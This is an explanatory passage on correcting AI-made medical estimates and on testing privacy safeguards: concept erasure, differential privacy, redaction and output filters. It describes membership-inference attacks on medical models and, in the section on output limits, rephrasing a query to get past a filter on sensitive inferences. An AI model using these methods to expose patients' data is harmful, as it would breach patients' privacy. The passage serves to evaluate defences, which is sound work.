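Rights of correction work best when an estimate uses a wrong fact, such as a dog's prescription counted as its owner's. The patient can have the fact corrected and ask for a new calculation, but she first has to learn which facts mattered. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an understandable explanation of how the organisation used her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but the organisation might explain how different data would have changed the result, which is what Kathryn needed to know about her dogs' prescriptions.

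Sometimes the facts about a patient are right but the model is badly calibrated, for example if only 5 of every 100 people given a 30% risk of addiction are addicted. A patient can't discover this from her own record, because detecting it requires the outcomes of many patients. A regulator could check the model, or the law could require the organisation to justify it, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose with their right to reasonable inferences.

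The hardest case is an estimate that is correctly calculated but wrong about the patient. If a model gives 100 women a 30% chance of addiction and 30 of them are addicted, the estimate is correct for the group. The other 70 can't show that their scores are miscalculated, and an American hospital could refuse to amend those scores on the ground that they are accurate.

European data protection authorities considered this problem in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. In their example, a doctor's computer places a man in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if he never becomes ill, because it only describes a risk. He can still add information, such as the result of a more detailed examination.

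The Court of Justice's ruling in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), about a candidate who wanted to see his marked exam paper, could give patients a stronger argument. The court held that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. The woman's score is meant to help a doctor treat her. If the doctor has since established that she hardly drinks, a record that shows the score without that conclusion is incomplete for that purpose, even though the calculation was correct.

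How a hospital stores the result also affects what she can challenge. A model may correctly calculate a 30% risk of alcohol addiction, but the label "probable alcoholic" would be false, because a 30% risk means she probably is not addicted. The estimate is easier to check and replace if the hospital keeps the original probability, its date and the model version. If the hospital stores only the label, the next doctor may not realise that it came from a model.

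Deleting a wrong estimate would be more thorough than adding a note of disagreement, but it could also destroy evidence. If a doctor refused the woman painkillers because of the score, she may need the record to show why. The hospital would often do better to remove the score from the screen doctors see, keep it in a restricted archive, and notify everyone who received it.

These rights to correct an estimate don't help a woman if the estimate about her is right. If she is addicted and doesn't want her employer to know, she needs rules about who can make the estimate, receive it and act on it.

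## Tests of technical safeguards

Technical safeguards are meant to make some kinds of misuse difficult even for people who would break the rules about who may infer an addiction or see the result. Developers can remove a trait from the data they share, add noise while training a model, redact more of a clinical note, or restrict who uses a model and what it returns. These measures address different risks, so one that prevents a leak of training data may do nothing to stop a model from inferring a new patient's addiction.

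### Erasing a trait from embeddings

Some hospitals may share embeddings instead of scans, but a classifier can infer a patient's sex or race from the embeddings. Concept erasure alters the embeddings so that a given class of models can no longer infer a chosen trait. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that provably prevents every linear classifier from inferring the trait, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

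For a trait with two groups, such as recorded sex, LEACE makes the average embedding the same in both:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is one embedding and μ is the average of all of them. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, which are unrelated and vary equally. Women's embeddings average (2, 5), men's average (0, 5), and the two groups are the same size. LEACE sets the first number to 1 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged.

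A more flexible classifier might still infer patients' sex. If the second number is 5 for all men, 3 for half of the women and 7 for the other half, both groups average 5, but the number's distance from 5 reveals each person's sex.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes between groups having equal averages across the whole dataset, which LEACE guarantees, and having equal averages among patients with the same diagnosis. For example, suppose a number is high in sick women and healthy men, and low in healthy women and sick men. Women and men can then have the same average overall, but anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can infer the patient's sex from the number.

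### What a neural network could still recover

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from embeddings of Stanford chest X-rays. They then trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recover each trait. The table gives the AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder built for X-rays.

| Trait | Linear, before | Linear, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after |
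|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Age group | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

The neural network inferred sex almost as well after LEACE erasure as before. With another encoder, BiomedCLIP, the network's AUROC for sex fell from 0.914 to 0.794. A hospital that relied on LEACE to keep these traits secret would therefore not be protected against people who used a slightly better classifier.

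Even the linear classifier still scored 0.683 for sex. The researchers suggest this is because they applied LEACE to single X-rays but tested it on each patient's average embedding. Another possible reason is that, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, equal averages do not force the AUROC of every linear score down to 0.5.

Newer methods try to defeat non-linear classifiers as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a trade-off between removing the trait and keeping as much other information as possible. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test on short biographies. After erasure, three kinds of non-linear classifier inferred gender with 54% to 57% accuracy, close to the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. They could still infer the person's profession about 74% of the time. Researchers would have to reproduce this result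 on medical data before a hospital could rely on the method.

Erasure also requires someone to choose the trait in advance and to know which patients have it. To erase addiction, a hospital would need a list of its addicted patients, and it would wrongly count those who never told anyone as not addicted. Anyone with the original scan can also compute a new embedding with nothing erased.

### Effects of erasure on diagnosis

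Erasure may be more useful for making diagnoses fairer. In the Stanford data, models missed disease, labelling X-rays as having no finding, more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. After Askari and Golnari erased the three traits, this gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The gap between Black and White patients barely changed with RAD-DINO. It fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but this drop could be due to chance. Average AUROC for the diagnoses fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

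The gap can narrow because the models miss more disease in older patients, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that young patients are better off. With BiomedCLIP, the rate of missed disease in patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's rate to 3.5 points above it. The researchers also fitted LEACE on all the patients, including those used for testing, so it may work less well on new patients.

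Removing any direction from an embedding can lower accuracy, whatever that direction encodes. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) describes a control for this. Researchers shuffle the sex and age labels among patients, erase the meaningless directions these produce, and repeat this 100 times. If erasing the real sex and age directions lowers accuracy more than erasing nearly all of the shuffled ones, the real directions also carried information that helped with the diagnosis. Askari and Golnari report no such control, so part of the small accuracy loss they found may have nothing to do with sex, race or age.

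### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a model whether its developers trained it on a given person's record. For a model trained on ordinary chest X-rays, this reveals little more than that the person once had an X-ray at a certain hospital. It reveals much more if everyone in the training data had the same illness. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients to predict how well immunotherapy will work.

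The attack works because models usually give slightly more confident predictions for records they were trained on. An attacker who already has a patient's record submits it to the model and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained without that record.

The researchers audited models trained on seven datasets: two collections of chest X-rays, one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye images and ECGs, and one of emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They could then compare, for every record, the models that had trained on it with those that had not:

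AUC = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²)]

μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models not trained on it, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a given value. If the two means are two standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.92. Each patient's score was the highest score among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough.

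In every dataset, the attack worked very well on a small group of patients, even though its average success was close to chance. For example, if the attack had an AUC of 0.50 for 9,900 patients and 1.00 for another 100, the mean AUC would be only 0.505.

Taking each patient's highest score makes patients with many records look more exposed, partly by chance. Askari and Golnari found that most of this effect disappeared when they averaged the scores instead. But chance can't explain the near-perfect scores, because when they assigned membership at random, only about 1% of patients scored above 0.61.

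### The most exposed patients

Patients from small groups were often the most exposed. Knolle and colleagues examined the most vulnerable 1% of emergency department records. Medicaid patients' records were more than twice as common in this 1% as in the whole dataset. Black patients' records were 31% more common, and cancer patients' records were 18% more common. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable mammograms as among all mammograms, although the researchers had trained the mammogram models only to estimate breast density.

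A likely reason is that a model has fewer similar examples to learn a general pattern from, so it depends more on the individual record. This fits Askari and Golnari's result that patients with unusual findings, or with few similar patients in the data, were more exposed. How clearly a patient's embedding showed their sex, race or age made almost no difference to their exposure, so erasing those traits left membership leakage unchanged. On one RAD-DINO model, for example, the attack's AUC was 0.694 before the erasure and 0.695 after.

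Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available X-ray models. The attack needed little computing power because it used a single ready-made model for comparison, and it achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. In this test, all the training patients came from one hospital and all the other patients came from another, so the attack may have succeeded partly by recognising the hospital.

### Smaller models and shorter training

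Larger models exposed more patients. In the skin dataset, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 on none of the images with the smallest model, but on about one in ten with a much larger model. The larger model was also considerably better at diagnosis, so a hospital would have to give up some diagnostic accuracy to avoid the risk. On the Stanford X-rays, though, the largest models exposed more patients without being more accurate.

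Askari and Golnari found a way to reduce the leak with fewer resources when developers keep an encoder fixed and train only the last part of the model, the head. They compared a linear head with a larger one that had an extra layer of 512 units, using RAD-DINO and the Stanford X-rays.

| Head | Passes through the data | Diagnostic AUROC | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.772 | 0.694 |
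| Larger | 30 | 0.766 | 0.907 |
| Larger | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

After 30 training passes, the larger head leaked far more than the linear head and was no better at diagnosis. After 5 passes it leaked only as much as the linear head, so leakage depended on training length as well as head size. However, stopping early lowered the diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP on another collection.

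Even with a membership AUC of 0.907, an attacker cannot be sure about most patients. At a strict cut-off that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 records outside the training data, the attack found 12% of training records with the larger head and 3% with the linear one. Half of the records in the experiment were training records. If only 1% of an attacker's candidates were in the training data, about 44% of the flags at that cut-off would be wrong with the larger head and 78% with the linear one.

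### Training with noise

Differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, can also apply to training. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, review 74 studies and describe the usual method. For each record i in a small batch, the procedure calculates a gradient gᵢ, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the batch before adjusting the model:

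clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C ÷ length of gᵢ)

adjustment = −η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

η sets how far the model moves at each step. If C is 1 and an X-ray with a very rare finding has a gradient of length 10, the procedure cuts the gradient to length 1. The noise then hides most of what is left. This protects the patient but makes the rare finding harder for the model to learn.

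Knolle and colleagues found that private training reduced the attack's success, and more noise reduced it further. At a strict setting (ε = 1), some patients were still more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee covered single records, but these patients had contributed several. In the simplest form of differential privacy, one record at this setting can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, while five records from one patient can make it up to 148 times as likely. To protect such patients properly, developers have to apply the limit to all of a patient's records together.

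Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker needs only the finished model.

Differentially private training protects the patients in the training data but, as in Dwork's smoking example, does not stop a model from inferring traits of new patients. An addiction model trained this way can still flag a new patient for possible addiction, though it might be less accurate, only because the noise added in training makes the model worse in general.

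### What the noise costs

The loss of accuracy depends greatly on what the model learned before private training. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to detect five findings, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table gives average AUROCs.

| What the model had learned from first | No privacy | ε of at most 1 |
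|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Boston chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Boston chest X-rays, with private training | 0.844 | 0.772 |

A model already trained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy adjustments. The researchers reduced the drop in performance further by training only a small set of added values instead of the whole network. On the Stanford X-rays, strict privacy then lowered AUROC by 2.5 points instead of 5.5.

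The best results in the table give no protection to the Boston patients whose X-rays the model was first trained on. Protecting them too lowered performance by about 5 more points at the strict setting. Their guarantee was also weak, with an ε of 7.93, which could allow one X-ray to make an outcome almost 2,800 times as likely. Real attacks usually achieve much less than this limit, but patients who hear that a model is "differentially private" still have reason to ask for its ε.

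Even the best model's specificity fell from 78% to 72% under strict privacy, so false alarms rose from 22 to 28 per 100 X-rays without the finding. Accuracy was usually lowest in patients aged 70 and over, and the gap between the best and worst age groups grew slightly, from 3.9 to 4.4 points. Most of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed did not check how the noise affected different groups.

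Georg Kaissis, one of the audit's researchers, says in a Technical University of Munich statement (TUM, 2026) that differential privacy makes changes too small to affect a model's calculations. That is too optimistic for strict settings, though it may be nearly true for weak ones. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that few hospitals or clinics use such tools.

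### Redacting more of a note

Stronger redaction makes it harder to work out whom a note describes. Its main drawback is that it also removes words doctors need. For example, a program that misclassifies "Parkinson's" as a surname deletes a diagnosis.

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several redaction tools on 204 Canadian referral letters and 2,000 American discharge summaries. For three tools on each set, a computer scientist and a physician checked 500 words or parts of words that each tool had wrongly removed. Depending on the tool, 14 to 89 of the 500 mattered clinically in the letters, and 252 to 444 in the summaries. Physicians rated most of these losses as serious.

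Llama 3.3, a language model, had the worst score for the letters, 89, but it made far fewer wrong removals in total than the tool that scored 14 (2,404 compared with 29,609). As a result, it deleted about 430 clinically important items from the letters, while the other tool deleted about 830. Llama 3.3 also missed less than 1% of the identifying text in the letters, but it missed about 6% in the discharge summaries, so a hospital would have to test a tool on its own notes.

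Differential privacy can also be applied to text by replacing each word with a randomly chosen word of similar meaning. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with redaction on 102 intensive care notes. To measure how much medical content survived, they trained a model on the altered notes to recognise drugs and disorders. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses items or labels them wrongly, was 0.91 at baseline and 0.97 after redaction by a language model. With random word replacement, the score never exceeded 0.51, even at privacy settings too weak to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

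The rise from 0.91 to 0.97 is probably noise in a small test, but the drop below 0.51 is too large to be noise. However, the redaction was far from complete, as even GPT-4o, the most thorough of the language models, missed 310 of 879 identifying items. It is an old model, and current ones would probably miss fewer.

Redacting every name and place would still leave the medical content from which models infer traits, such as the word "pale" in nurses' notes. If a hospital kept deleting such words, its notes would eventually become useless for care.

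### Secure environments and limits on outputs

A secure research environment, such as the one that holds Foresight, makes records much harder to copy. But an approved user working inside it could still infer that a patient has an addiction unless someone reviews the purpose of each analysis.

The models that researchers take out of the system are also harder to check than ordinary results. Staff can look through a table for groups small enough to identify someone, but they can't tell whether an X-ray model contains a patient's details by reading its 49.5 million adjustable values. Keeping the model inside the system avoids this problem, but then doctors elsewhere can't use it.

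Once a model is in use, a hospital can restrict who has access and what the model returns. The attacks in the Knolle audit rely on exact probabilities, so returning "pneumonia likely" instead of 78% would make them harder. But doctors would lose useful information, and attackers can sometimes tell from labels alone whether a patient's record was in the training data, by testing how much they can alter the record before the label changes. Limiting the number of queries per user would do little to stop someone interested in one patient, because an attacker who can see exact probabilities needs to submit that patient's record only once.

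A hospital could also block staff from asking a model like Comet certain questions, such as whether a patient is addicted to alcohol. But Comet also predicts prescriptions, so a user could instead ask how likely the patient is to receive naltrexone, which doctors prescribe for addiction. Blocking that question too would hinder a pharmacist with a good reason to ask it. There seem to be no published tests of how well such filters prevent the inference of sensitive traits from patient records.

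### Testing before release

Physics World and TUM report that the audit team wants developers to assess a model's risks before release. The results should show the risk to individual patients, since an average can hide the few who are badly exposed. This is feasible for small models. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one graphics processor. But training a model the size of Comet 200 times would be far too expensive.

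Developers therefore have to use less demanding tests, which can miss a leak. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) says that a standard membership test substantially underestimates leakage, and that models trained on small groups of hospital patients often memorise more. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* says that passing such tests does not guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

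A model may be safe to release even if an attack on it succeeds. When an attack can tell whether a person's record was in the training data, Tonekaboni and colleagues would fail the model only if the attacker needs information that could identify one person, such as a unique diagnosis. That standard is sensible for a general hospital model but too lenient for one trained only on people with HIV, because an attacker may already know whose record it is and would learn that the person has HIV.

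Developers can also test which traits a model infers, but only if they have labels for those traits. A test for sex, race and age would not have revealed that chest X-rays contain information about patients' insurance.

### Safeguards for each route to harm

None of these safeguards tests whether an inference about a patient is true or prevents false medical claims. Preventing false claims requires checks on the research itself, such as replication and trials. The table divides the exposure of sensitive traits into three cases because a safeguard that protects patients whose records trained the model may not protect later patients whose records did not.

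| Route to harm | Safeguard tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed trait: patient in the training data | Private training; smaller heads or shorter training | Less membership leakage, sometimes with a loss of accuracy |
| Exposed trait: patient in shared notes | Redaction | Fewer identifiers, but some remain and medical content is lost |
| Exposed trait: new patient | Concept erasure, for shared embeddings only | Sex still readable by a neural network; no tested defence if someone has the original record |
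| Wrong inference about a patient | None | No tested defence; strict private training adds errors |
| Hidden use of a trait in diagnosis | Concept erasure | Narrower age gaps in one collection; unclear for race |
| False general claim | None | No tested defence among these safeguards |
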